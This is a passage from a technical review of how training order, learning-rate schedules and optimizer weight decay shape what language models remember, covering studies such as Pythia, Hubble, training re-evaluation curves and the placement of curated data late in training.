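Lesci and colleagues measured the persistent effect by averaging across batches that the model had read the same number of steps earlier. The average leveled off after about 25,000 steps, or 52 billion tokens. It was higher in larger models, and the smallest model showed no persistent effect. The line that Chang and colleagues fitted to OLMo 7B reaches zero after about the same number of steps, so a plateau above zero would mean that extrapolating the line overstates the eventual forgetting. The plateau may be partly an artifact. Only batches from the start of the run can be 80,000 steps old by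 the end of the first pass, and early batches tended to start with the largest effects. Those larger starting effects could hide a slow, continuing decline in the oldest part of the curve.

At the end of the first pass, the order of early and late text had reversed. The last batches showed the largest residual effect, while many earlier ones showed no statistically significant effect. With only 100 sequences per block, a small effect can easily go undetected. Banaei and colleagues averaged their small gain over 4,832 pairs of documents, and with the same scatter, an average over 100 would have an error about seven times as large. A small residual effect of early text could therefore be undetectable in any one block and still appear in an average over many blocks, as it does in the persistent results.

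Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the reversal, because large early updates record a batch strongly but also overwrite what the model learned from earlier batches, while small late updates do less of both. They attribute the conflict with *Pythia* to differences in measures and statistical methods. Their own results support the explanation about measures, since most of the instantaneous effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared when they replaced log-likelihood with the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. An exact match over 32 tokens is an even coarser measure.

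In their 2026 essay, Biderman and colleagues describe the 2023 finding as an initial null result and write that more refined work, by Lesci and colleagues and by Kuditipudi and colleagues (2026), confirmed the original hypothesis. The newer work supports the prediction more clearly than the reasoning behind it. The 2023 researchers expected late text to survive because the model had less time to rework it, whereas Lesci and colleagues point to the size of the updates. Evidence that late text is remembered better does not by itself favor either explanation.

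The memorization profiles were also similar across sizes, and the profile of the 410-million-parameter model predicted that of the largest one well. However, the six models do not independently confirm the recency effect, because they were all trained on the same batches in the same order. A batch with unusually memorable text could stand out in all of them.

### Placing the same texts early or late

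To separate the effect of a text's position from the effect of its content, Wei and colleagues controlled when planted texts appeared in the training of six additional *Hubble* models. Each model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens in 48,000 steps. The planted texts appeared only in the first or second half of the run for two of the models, and only in one of its quarters for the other four. They included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and test questions. As in the other *Hubble* runs, a random draw set the number of copies of each text. Some texts got none and could be used for comparison.

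Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on the texts only in the first quarter of the run had not memorized them by the end. A model trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more of them than one trained on copies spread throughout the run, and testers could extract more of them from it.

The researchers also tracked memory of the texts with 256 copies through the run by testing a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. For the Wikipedia passages, they measured log-likelihood. For the news sentences, they tested whether the model chose the sentence it had been trained on over another with the same meaning. In all four quarter runs, both measures rose while the copies were arriving, peaked after the last copy, and then declined.

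The next table compares the four windows. The learning rates are calculated from the schedule that Wei and colleagues describe, a warmup over the first 5 percent of the run followed by a cosine decay to 10 percent of the peak.

| When the model read the planted texts | Tokens read afterwards | Learning rate, as a percentage of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 75 billion | rises to 100, then falls to 91 |
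| Second quarter | 50 billion | 91 to 59 |
| Third quarter | 25 billion | 59 to 25 |
| Last quarter | none | 25 to 10 |

The comparison between the first and last quarters is the most informative because the number of copies and their spacing are the same. The late texts had the smallest updates but no later training to erase them, and the model remembered them better than the early texts. On this schedule, being recent helped more than the low learning rate hurt. All six runs used the same schedule, so they cannot show how the result would change if the rate fell earlier, later or further.

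The comparison with the spread-out copies is harder to interpret because the spacing also differs. The 256 copies of a text are about 190 steps apart on average when spread over a whole run, but about 47 steps apart within one quarter. The model has less time to forget between closer copies, so the shorter spacing may explain some of the last-quarter model's advantage.

Wei and colleagues also describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized. The first-quarter texts could have left a trace too weak for these tests to detect, much as Jagielski and colleagues found that a membership attack still worked on images after the classifier's accuracy on them had leveled off. The runs do establish a large practical difference between early and late text, so Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early, as Lesci and colleagues did based on the Pythia models.

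### Moving whole batches

The inserted texts in *Hubble* were often repeated many times. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, instead changed the order of ordinary training batches. They trained a 636-million-parameter model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, divided into eight batches for this experiment. They fixed one batch at a chosen position, shuffled the other seven, and measured the finished model's perplexity on the fixed batch, averaging over several shuffles. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a lower value means better predictions.

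Perplexity was lower for batches that came later in training. The model also predicted text it had not been trained on better when a similar batch had come late. For unseen text that did not resemble the batch, the batch's position made little difference or had no consistent effect.

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to predict the results of different orders without retraining, since even eight batches can be arranged in 40,320 ways. Their method trains the model once in a reference order and saves its parameters θ after every batch. It then calculates the update Γ that each batch would have produced at each of those points. To follow a new order, it adjusts those updates for the distance between the new parameters γ and the saved ones:

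γ_{t+1} = γ_t − η · [Γ(θ_t, B) + (γ_t − θ_t) · ∇Γ(θ_t, B)]

Here η is the learning rate, B is the next batch in the new order, and ∇Γ describes how the update changes with the parameters. In a separate accuracy test with eight batches, the perplexity estimates were off by 0.0165 on average, or 0.0085 with a further correction term. Random guesses within the range of the real results were off by 0.0205, so without that term the estimates were only modestly better than guessing. The finding about late batches does not depend on these estimates, because models that Yang and colleagues retrained showed the same pattern.

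The direction of the study's result is more useful than its size, because the reported perplexities are implausibly low for a small model trained on so little text. They are about 1.4 on WikiText, equivalent to giving each correct next token a probability of around 70 percent, which suggests that the calculation differs from the usual one.

### Extraction from finished and unfinished models

Text read late in training also appears to be easier to extract. Wei and colleagues attribute this finding to *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) and describe their own last-quarter result as consistent with it.

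Forgetting does not remove early text from checkpoints that were already saved. More and colleagues found that attacks on earlier checkpoints and smaller models can extract different information than an attack on a single finished model does. An attacker who combined several such attacks could as much as double the risk of extraction. This matters for open projects such as Pythia, which publish checkpoints from throughout training. A developer who puts private text early may protect it in the final model but still expose it in an intermediate checkpoint.

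### How far the findings extend

In an observational study, Lesci and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary text in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, but they used only one data order and small samples from each part of the run. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues controlled when texts appeared in training, but only at 1 billion parameters, and their clearest forgetting curves are for texts with 256 copies. Pythia's data order cannot explain the *Hubble* result, and repeated copies are unlikely to explain the result in deduplicated Pythia. Together, the studies are strong evidence that text from the end of a run is remembered better than text from the beginning, at least in models of about this size.

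The evidence is much less clear about the order of points in between. In their 2026 essay, Biderman and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues (2024) as evidence that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training, and also that later checkpoints memorize more readily, even when the sequences are unlike the training data. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how much capacity the model has left, how well it already handles language, and what other data compete for that capacity. How readily a model absorbs a text also differs from how long it keeps it, so late text could still be remembered better at the end of the run even if absorption peaks early.

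All these runs are small by current standards. The largest Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens and each of the *Hubble* timing models on 100 billion, while *Olmo 3* was pretrained on nearly 6 trillion. A longer run gives a model more time to forget early text, but larger models forget more slowly, so it is uncertain how large the advantage of late text is in leading models. The Pythia and *Hubble* runs also used one shuffled corpus throughout, so the advantage they show for late text does not depend on the better data that developers now often save for mid-training.

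## How the optimizer weights each training step

Text seen late in training produces smaller updates, but those updates have less time to fade. How these two effects balance depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns each batch into a change in the parameters. For AdamW, simple arithmetic gives the balance at every step of a run.

### AdamW as a running average

At each step, AdamW adds an update computed from the current and recent batches. It also shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero, which is the weight decay in its name:

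θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_{t−1} − η_t U_t

Here θ_t stands for the parameters after step t, η_t for the learning rate, and λ for the weight decay strength, typically 0.1 in language models. U_t is the update before the learning rate scales it. AdamW computes U_t by dividing a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so all parameters move by roughly similar amounts.

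Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, pointed out that the whole rule is itself a running average. In an exponential moving average, each new value x_t receives a share α and the old average keeps the rest:

new average = (1 − α) · old average + α · x_t

AdamW takes this form if α = η_t λ and x_t = −U_t/λ. A trained model's parameters are therefore an average of all the updates in the run, plus whatever remains of the random starting values.

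Suppose a run has only three steps, with ηλ at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 in turn. The first update enters the average with a share of 0.10, which the second step shrinks to 0.095 and the third to 0.094. The second update enters at 0.05 and ends at 0.0495, and the third has a share of 0.01. The starting values keep the remaining 0.846. In a real run, ηλ is thousands of times smaller, but there are so many more steps that almost nothing of the starting values is left.

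Wang and Aitchison worked out the shares for a fixed learning rate. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, extended the calculation to any schedule. In a run of T steps, the update from step i ends with the share

c_i = η_i λ · ∏_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 − η_j λ)

In the update weight, the factor η_i λ is the share with which the update from step i enters, and the product over later steps is the fraction of it that survives them. Because ηλ is tiny, this product is very nearly exp(−λ × the sum of all later learning rates). A thousand later steps at half the peak learning rate therefore shrink an update as much as 500 steps at the peak rate.

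### The timescale

An update loses about 63 percent of its share over 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, this is about 33,000 steps. It is more useful to express the timescale as a fraction of the run:

τ = 1/(ηλT)

where η is the peak learning rate. If the run above lasts 333,000 steps, τ is 0.1. Doubling the peak rate, the weight decay or the number of steps halves τ, and the model then averages over a smaller part of its training data.

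Wang and Aitchison tested which timescale gives the best model. They trained image classifiers on subsets of an image dataset, and a 124-million-parameter language model on a quarter, half and all of a web corpus. The best weight decay fell as the dataset grew, but the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed. Later work on language models trained for a single pass through their data found that the best τ shrinks as the number of training tokens per parameter grows. On those results, the longer a model trains, the larger the share of its updates that should fade.

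### A worked example

This example assumes τ = 0.1 and ignores the warmup. Let u be the fraction of the run that remains after a step, so u falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

With a constant learning rate, every update starts with the same weight, so final weights differ only because earlier updates shrink more during later training. An update's final weight is proportional to e^(−u/τ), where u is the amount of training after the update and τ is the timescale of the shrinking. If training lasts 10τ, the first step ends with e^(−10), or about 1/22,000, of the last step's weight.

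With linear decay to zero, the learning rate is proportional to u. The later learning rates add up to the area of a triangle, which is proportional to u²/2, so

c ∝ u · exp(−u²/2τ)

The weight peaks where its derivative is zero, at u = √τ, which is 0.316 here, or about 68 percent of the way through the run. The first step ends with about 1/28 of the peak weight. A step taken with 1 percent of the run left has about 1/19, because its learning rate was so low. With τ = 0.3, the peak would come earlier, at 45 percent of the run.

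The table gives the calculated update weight under four schedules with the same peak learning rate and weight decay. Each figure is a percentage of the highest weight in that run, except in the last row.

| Point in the run | Constant | Linear decay to zero | Cosine, down to 10% | WSD, linear to zero over the last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.005 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 23 | 21 | 0.4 |
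| 50% | 0.7 | 75 | 81 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 95 | 89 | 52 |
| 90% | 37 | 50 | 61 | 91 |
| 95% | 61 | 26 | 55 | 55 |
| 99% | 90 | 5 | 55 | 12 |
| End | 100 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Last tenth's share of the total weight | 63 | 5 | 10 | 22 |

The two schedules that decay throughout spread the weight widely across training steps, while WSD concentrates it near the end because its long stretch at the peak learning rate keeps shrinking the weight of earlier steps. The first half of the run gets 28 percent of the total weight under linear decay to zero and less than 2 percent under WSD. Developers who switch schedules usually retune the learning rate too, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

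The cosine schedule ends at 10 percent of the peak learning rate, so its last steps still have more than half the weight of the highest-weighted step, while the first step has about 2 percent. This fits what *Hubble* found, that copies from the last quarter of a cosine run left a much stronger trace than copies from the first quarter.

The formula leaves out momentum, which spreads a batch's gradient over many updates. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) shows that this spreading gives batches unequal weights in short fine-tuning runs. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, and ignoring AdamW's correction for early steps, only 10 percent of the last batch's gradient has been applied when training stops. This matters in a run of a few dozen steps but hardly at all in one of a hundred thousand.

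### Overfitting to the end of the data

*Straight to Zero*, a study from the chip company Cerebras, mainly looked for the best learning-rate schedule. A 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with linear decay to zero reached a lower loss than one of the same size trained on 200 tokens per parameter with decay to 10 percent of the peak rate. The paper's explanation is that random noise in the gradients is the main obstacle late in a run, and that averaging over many updates cancels more of it.

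The study also tested finished models on their own training batches, in the original order. With a constant learning rate or decay to 10 percent, the models had an unusually low loss on the last batches, which the paper describes as strong overfitting to the end of the data. Models trained with decay to zero didn't show this drop, and their loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end. This matches the bottom rows of the table above, where the update weight ends at zero only for the runs that decay to zero.

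### The training re-evaluation curve

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, turned this test into a general tool. The training re-evaluation curve (TREC) is

L_re(t) = loss of the finished model on the batch it read at step t

The ordinary training curve records the loss on each batch as the model trains on it, so it nearly always slopes down. The TREC records the loss on the same batches using only the final parameters. If all batches came from the same shuffled corpus and the model retained them equally well, the TREC would be flat. In practice it starts near the loss on unseen text, falls to a minimum and often rises again near the end. It corresponds to the last-checkpoint slice of the memorization profiles that Lesci and colleagues estimated.

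Bergsma and colleagues computed 578 of these curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, trained on between 20 and 1,280 tokens per parameter. For a given type of schedule, τ largely determined the curve's shape, whether they changed τ through the batch size, the learning rate or the weight decay. The curve for a model with 3.3 billion parameters also matched the curve for one with 111 million, although the larger model took about a thousand times as much computation to train. Changing AdamW's momentum, or removing it, raised or lowered the whole curve but barely affected its shape.

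However, the valley became shallower as the number of tokens per parameter rose, so a batch's position mattered less for a small model trained for a very long time. With batches of 8,064 sequences, far beyond the size at which larger batches stop being efficient, the curve no longer resembled the others.

### Why the update weight is not enough

The update weight only partly explains the TREC. If it were the only factor, the curve would be lowest where the weight is highest. In runs with a cyclic learning rate, which repeatedly rises and falls to zero, the curve returned to its baseline wherever the rate had fallen to zero, and late in the run it dipped wherever the update weight was high. Early in the run, similar rises in the update weight had much less effect.

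Bergsma and colleagues therefore added a second factor:

predicted TREC = 1 − c(t)^p · t^m

Here t is the fraction of training completed and c(t) is the update weight at that point. The prediction covers only the shape of the curve, on a scale where 1 is the baseline. They fixed p at 0.5, and m controls how late in the run the update weight begins to count. They used the models with 111 million parameters to fit a rule that predicts m from τ and the number of tokens per parameter. With this rule, the correlation between predicted and measured curves was between 0.97 and 0.99 at every size up to 3.3 billion parameters. In a test at 610 million parameters, using a single value of m for all runs lowered the correlation to 0.84.

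The extra factor is needed because later training changes which parameter values best fit an earlier batch. The best value for one parameter depends on the values of the others. Suppose an early batch pulls a parameter towards 2 because that value best predicts the batch's text at that point. By the end of the run, the surrounding parameters have changed so much that −1 would predict the same text better. Whatever remains of the early update now pushes the parameter in the wrong direction, however large its share of the average.

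Bergsma and colleagues call this minimizer drift. They use a simplified model with one parameter, where the best value for a batch when the model trains on it is r times the best value for that batch at the end of training. An old update still helps if r is near 1, does nothing if r is near 0 and does harm if r is negative. The simplified model explains why some correction is necessary, but the form t^m comes from fitting curves, not from the theory.

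A comparison of two models with 3.9 billion parameters supports the idea of drift. Both trained on the same data with the same learning rates, weight decay and batch size, so each step had the same update weight in both models. One started from random parameters and the other from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. The pretrained model's TREC followed the update weights closely. The new model's TREC stayed near the baseline for most of the run and followed the update weights only near the end. A new model's parameters move much further, and its early updates become outdated.

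Drift is also a reason not to try to prevent all forgetting in pretraining, because the model gains little by keeping an old update that no longer suits even the batch it came from. In theory, a developer could choose a learning-rate schedule whose high early update weights exactly offset the drift and make the TREC flat. The learning rate would have to fall very steeply, and Bergsma and colleagues note that such schedules have produced worse models than gentler ones.

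### Placing code in different tenths of a run

Bergsma and colleagues hypothesized that a low point on the TREC, where a model best retains ordinary batches, is also the best place for a limited supply of valuable data. They tested this with models of 610 million parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Of these, 45 billion came from a general mixture without any files from the code-sharing site GitHub, and 5 billion came from a mixture with 30 percent GitHub files. Each of ten models received the code-rich tokens in a different tenth of the run. The researchers did this for each of three learning-rate schedules, making 30 models in all, and measured each model's loss on unseen text from the code-rich mixture.

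For all three schedules, the best tenth was the one with the lowest TREC. The most informative schedule was a step decay that cut the learning rate to 1 percent of its peak after 70 percent of the run. The TREC rose after the cut, and the code-rich data worked best before it, so the quick fall in ordinary training loss after the cut did not mark the best place for that data. Always putting the best data last would have failed on this schedule.

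With linear decay to zero, the model retained the last tenth best, although the curve turned upward just before the end. The reported settings imply that τ was about 0.10, so the worked example applies almost exactly, and the update weight must have peaked around 70 percent of the way through. The last tenth held only about 5 percent of the total weight. For the formula to reproduce the result, m has to be about 5, which puts the lowest point of the curve at roughly 92 percent of the run. Based on the update weight alone, the best place for the code would have been much earlier, which shows how much the drift factor matters.

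All 30 models did better on code than a model trained only on the general mixture. However, spreading the code-rich tokens evenly through the run worked better than every placement except the best one, so a developer who is unsure of the best position loses little by spreading the data evenly. The code-rich data raised loss on unseen general text most when it replaced general text at the low point of the TREC, which also confirms that data at this position has the most influence.

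Each combination of schedule and position had only one model, so small differences between neighboring tenths could be due to chance. The agreement across three schedules is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

### A test after the learning rate had reached zero

The second placement test used the 3.9-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 900 billion tokens, by which point its learning rate had fallen to zero. Bergsma and colleagues extended this finished run, a form of continual pretraining, by raising the learning rate again and training on another 18 billion tokens while lowering the rate back to zero. For 234 of the 3,303 steps, about 1.3 billion tokens, they increased the share of web pages about mathematics in the training mixture from 2 to 28 percent. They either started these steps at step 1,980, where the TREC was low, or placed them at the end, where it had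 returned to its baseline.

The earlier placement gave a lower loss on unseen mathematical web pages at all three peak learning rates tested. The effects were small, since the special data covered only 0.14 percent of the model's training steps. Inserting the mathematics at the predicted low point of the original run, about 97 percent of the way through, worked as well as the best version of the extended training.

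Bergsma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose final phase on selected mathematics problems lasted only about three steps at a learning rate close to zero. Such cases fit their predictions, but the researchers did not retrain any of the published models to test those predictions.

### Comparing different optimizer settings

A TREC helps in choosing where to place data within a run, but it is a poor way to compare different runs. In the code experiment, placing data in the last tenth of the schedule that decayed to 10 percent gave a lower loss on unseen code than many placements in the decay-to-zero runs, even though the TREC loss there was higher.

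In the mathematics experiment, the TREC, computed on ordinary text, still predicted the loss on the mathematical pages the model had read, but it no longer predicted the loss on new ones. The highest of the three learning rates produced the deepest valley, so the model retained its recent training batches best. That rate also produced the worst results on unseen mathematics, and even well-placed data left the model worse than before the extra training.

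Bergsma and colleagues speculate that a model can reach the same low loss by memorizing a batch or by learning something general from it, and that high learning rates favor memorizing. A low point on the TREC therefore shows where a model fits its training text well, but the model may not be able to use what it learned there elsewhere.

Update weights are an even less direct measure of what the model knows. *Straight to Zero* acknowledges that the running-average view treats updates as fixed quantities, even though each update depends on the parameters produced by all earlier ones. In the example with linear decay, the first tenth of the run gets only about 1 percent of the total weight. Removing that tenth would still change every later update, so the 1 percent does not measure its full effect on the finished model.

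### Evidence from 2026

A mid-training experiment by Banaei and colleagues provides an independent check. They inserted documents throughout a stage in which the learning rate fell linearly to zero. At the end of the stage, the gain from training on a document depended only weakly on when it had been inserted. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates kept at most 21 percent of their peak gain. For the final gains to be nearly even, late documents must have started with much smaller gains, as their lower learning rate would suggest.

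This fits the idea of two opposing effects better than it fits the TREC formula. Mid-training came after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, so t was about 0.99 or higher throughout, and drift should have made little difference. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate below 0.0004, the update weight would also have fallen steadily from the start of the stage. Under those assumptions, the formula predicts that documents from the last tenth of the stage keep only about a quarter as much as those from the first tenth. The formula describes average batches in complete runs and may not apply to single documents in a short final stage.

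Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, studied forgetting in a very different task. They fine-tuned language models to name the web page that a search query leads to, with up to 201 million pages. In experiments with up to 32 million pages, the number of repetitions of a query-page pair and their timing determined whether a model retained it, while the total number of pairs in the training set did not. Models retained a pair best if they saw it late but while the learning rate was still high enough to learn it. The amount of forgetting tracked the sum of the learning rates after the model saw the pair, rather than the number of steps itself. The product in the update weight depends on the same sum, although minimizer drift would also increase with it.

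*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) uses a measure closely related to the TREC. For one checkpoint of a 100-million-parameter model, it compares the loss on text the model has already trained on with the loss on text it will train on next. The upcoming text serves as a baseline, like the held-out text of Lesci and colleagues.

### Muon and other optimizers

Since 2025, more developers have used an optimizer called Muon in place of AdamW for most of a model's parameters. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices, and Muon updates each matrix as a whole. It adjusts the running average of recent gradients so that the update has equal strength in every direction the gradients cover. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) describes the standard practice of using Muon for the matrices and AdamW for the remaining parameters, such as the vectors that represent individual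 tokens.

With weight decay, Muon also shrinks the old parameters by a factor of 1 − ηλ before it adds the new update, so the formula for AdamW's update weights also applies to Muon's updates. Bergsma and colleagues make the same point about a variant called MuonClip, but they tested their predictions only on AdamW, with and without weight decay. Without weight decay, nothing shrinks the old updates, so each update's weight is proportional to the learning rate at that step.

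In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) proposed weakening Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls. The shrinking factor becomes 1 − η²λ/η_max, where η_max is the peak rate. In the worked example with linear decay to zero, the weight would be proportional to u · exp(−u³/3τ). Early updates would then count for more, because the peak moves from 68 to 54 percent of the run and the first step has about 1/9 of the peak weight instead of 1/28. Apte's largest model, with about 930 million parameters, needed 30 percent fewer steps to reach the same loss.

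In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) found that most of this advantage came from comparing the two methods at the same settings. When Xin tuned the product of learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, about 90 percent of the gain disappeared in a model with 1.9 million active parameters. The small remaining advantage grew with model size, but the largest model had only 15 million active parameters. The scaled method also worked best with a larger product, which shortens the timescale and partly undoes the shift towards early updates. Xin took the tuning procedure from MAI-Base-2, a 2.8-trillion-parameter Microsoft model that also uses Muon, so at least one developer of very large models directly tunes the quantity that sets the timescale.

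An update's weight measures how much of the update remains, but not what kind of information it stored, so updates with equal weights may still lead models to memorize different things. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared how well models memorized ordinary sentences and sentences with their tokens in random order. Models trained with Muon began to memorize the scrambled sentences earlier in training than models trained with AdamW and reproduced them more accurately, but they were less accurate on the ordinary ones. The paper proposes that this is because Muon's updates act in more directions at once, which makes rote learning easier.

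## Where curated data works best as the learning rate falls

Curated text is much scarcer than ordinary web text, so developers try to use it when the model will gain most from it. Placing it late leaves less subsequent training to erase its effect, but the learning rate is usually lower by then, so the updates are smaller. In several experiments since 2025 that varied both the placement and the learning-rate schedule, the best placement depended on the schedule.

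Developers mostly want curated text to improve the model's abilities, not its recall of particular documents. They therefore judge where they place it in training by the model's loss on unseen text of the same kind or by its scores on standard tests.

### Why the loss drops during the decay

Under WSD, the loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant, then drops sharply once the decay begins. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, explain this with a river-valley analogy from Wen and colleagues (2024). Moving down the river represents lasting improvement, and the steep sides of the valley represent directions in which a small parameter error raises the loss a lot. At a high learning rate, the model moves quickly down the river, but random differences between batches keep pushing it up the sides. When the rate falls, the model settles towards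 the valley floor.

A simple calculation shows how much the learning rate matters. Suppose the loss in one steep direction is ½hx², where x is the distance from the valley floor and h the steepness, and each gradient contains random noise with variance σ². At a small constant learning rate η, the noise keeps the loss above the floor by an average of about

ησ²/4

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth eventually removes 90 percent of this excess. It also slows progress down the river to a tenth of its former speed, because that progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over the steps.

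Much of the sudden drop therefore reflects progress that the model had already made at the high learning rate but that noise had hidden, so the drop does not show that the model learns more than usual from the text it reads during the decay. In the step-decay runs of Bergsma and colleagues, for example, code data worked best when placed before the cut in the learning rate.

*MiniCPM*, a 2024 report on a family of small models, introduced WSD and combined it with better data late in training. The intuition, according to Kotha and Liang, is that good data should matter most at the end of training if the loss falls fastest there. WSD also lets developers test different late-stage data without repeating the earlier training, because they can run several decay phases from the same saved model.

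Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a test at the Chinese video company Bilibili in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They ran two decay phases of 50,000 steps from one checkpoint, both with a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias than before. In one phase, instruction data also made up 7 percent of the mixture. Adding it raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 43.75 to 51.21 percent, and on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, from 12.81 to 28.89. The score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 63.21 to 57.80. A small share of late data can therefore change a model's scores a lot, but no run received the same instruction data earlier, so the test cannot show whether adding it late was better.

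### Sorting a corpus by quality

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens of filtered web pages in different orders. A classifier had scored each page by how closely it resembled example answers for AI assistants and popular explanations on Reddit. The researchers ordered the pages randomly, from lowest score to highest, or from highest to lowest. They validated the models on 100,000 held-out pages with very high scores.

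At a constant learning rate, ordering the data from lowest to highest quality gave a clearly lower loss than random order. The advantage largely disappeared under cosine and WSD schedules that ended at 1/300 of the peak rate. Luo and colleagues then varied the length of the WSD decay between 0 and 37 percent of the run, and separately varied the final learning rate. The longer the decay or the lower the final rate, the less the model gained from sorting.

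They explain this by splitting the gradient into random noise and a signal that points towards lasting improvement. A lower learning rate shrinks both. This helps when the text is equally good throughout, because late in training the noise is the larger problem. If the best text comes last, lowering the rate also shrinks the most useful signal.

The benchmark results, averaged over eight tests, are less clear than the losses:

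| Learning-rate schedule | Random order | Rising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, to near zero | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| WSD, to near zero | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaging of the last six checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

With a cosine learning rate schedule, random order gave a lower loss than ordering the data by rising quality, but also a lower average score. Differences of about half a point between individual models could easily be due to chance, so the trend in the losses is better evidence than any single row of the table.

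Luo and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to decay the learning rate less, since sorted text worked best when the rate ended at about a third of its peak, while random order worked best when it fell almost to zero. The second is to keep the rate constant and average the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters), which cancels some of the noise without making the updates smaller. Their default is an exponential moving average over the last six checkpoints, with a weight of 0.2 on each newer checkpoint. As written, this gives the newest checkpoint 20 percent of the total weight and the oldest 33 percent. A plain average scored 50.94, almost the same as the default, so the exact weights seem to matter little. Sorting, averaging and a mild decay together raised the average score by 1.64 points over random order with a standard decay.

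In an experiment closer to mid-training, the models trained on 29 billion tokens of less filtered web text and then 5 billion tokens of better text. The baseline, with random order in both phases and a WSD decay, scored 47.49. Sorting both phases by quality, with a constant learning rate and averaging, raised this to 48.69. Sorting only the better text gave 47.45, no better than the baseline, so part of the benefit must come from the order of the less filtered text. Luo and colleagues suggest that if the worst pages come first, the model has time to forget them.

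The result also depends on the quality score. When Luo and colleagues sorted the pages by a different score, the sorted run ended with a higher loss than the random one, possibly because they had chosen the validation pages using the original score. Sorting with averaging still improved the benchmark results.

They illustrate the conflict between sorting and decay with a model that has only two parameters. One coordinate of the data moves steadily from a distance L to the ideal value as quality rises, and the other is random. Suppose that, after the decay, the finished model is roughly the average of the last n out of M data points. A larger n cancels more noise, but the average then lags further behind the newest and best data. Leaving out constants, the loss is

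L² · [(n/M)² + 1/n]

and it is lowest when n is proportional to M^(2/3). For a million data points, the best n is around 10,000, or 1 percent of the run. If the decay always covers the last 10 percent, n/M stays at 0.1 and the lag remains however much data the model reads. In this model, either a shorter decay or averaging over a suitable number of checkpoints solves the problem.

### Cosine and WSD with the same late data

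The shape of the schedule matters less when the data mixture stays the same throughout. Li and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens under cosine, linear and WSD schedules, and the three runs ended with almost the same loss. In another comparison, Bergsma and colleagues found that linear decay to zero gave a loss only about 0.84 percent lower than the best WSD run.

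Li and colleagues then compared four runs, two with a cosine schedule and two with WSD. In one run of each pair, they raised the share of curated text over the last 10 percent of training. WSD with the extra curated text had the best average benchmark score, 38.10. The extra curated text slightly lowered the score under cosine.

They conjecture that a model needs time to adapt to the new mixture, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. If both schedules fall to 10 percent of the peak, as in their comparison without extra curated text, the average rate over the last tenth of the run is about 11 percent of the peak under cosine and 55 percent under WSD with a linear decay. The late text would produce updates about five times as large under WSD. The evidence of harm under cosine is a slight difference between two runs, but the advantage of WSD fits what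 Luo and colleagues found about low learning rates.

### Scarce data and replay

Some valuable text is so scarce that developers repeat it many times. Kotha and Liang studied this case with models of 150 million parameters, each trained on 4 billion tokens in total. Most of the training data was general web text with code removed. The target data was only 4 million tokens from one of three sources: FineMath (mathematical web pages), StarCoder (program code), or Flan (instructions with answers).

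They express their results as data efficiency. First they trained reference models on different amounts of target data, from 4 to 64 million tokens, and fitted a curve of the form

L(D) = aD^b + c

where D is the number of target tokens and L the loss on unseen target text. For any other training method, the curve then shows how many target tokens the reference method would need to reach the same loss. If that number is 20 million for one method and 10 million for another, the first is twice as data-efficient.

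The learning-rate schedule had the largest effect. For mathematics, a WSD decay over the last 10 percent of training was 28 times as data-efficient as a decay over almost the whole run. In these tests, the target data was repeated 32 times and all placed at the end, where it filled the last 3.1 percent of the run. The average learning rate on this data was therefore about 16 percent of the peak under the short decay and only 1.6 percent under the long one. In earlier experiments with a cosine schedule, Kotha and Liang found that placing target data at the end was worse than spreading it evenly.

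They next tested replay, which protected general abilities and also improved performance on the target data. The table gives the gains in data efficiency. The first row compares fine-tuning with and without replay, using a separate cosine schedule for each stage. The other rows compare mid-training methods with a baseline that uses one WSD schedule and no replay, and puts all the target data at the end.

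| Change | FineMath | StarCoder | Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay during fine-tuning | 1.49 times | 1.09 times | 1.87 times |
| Replay during mid-training | 1.85 times | 1.53 times | 2.06 times |
| Best mixture, with some target data allowed earlier | 2.49 times | 1.53 times | 4.80 times |

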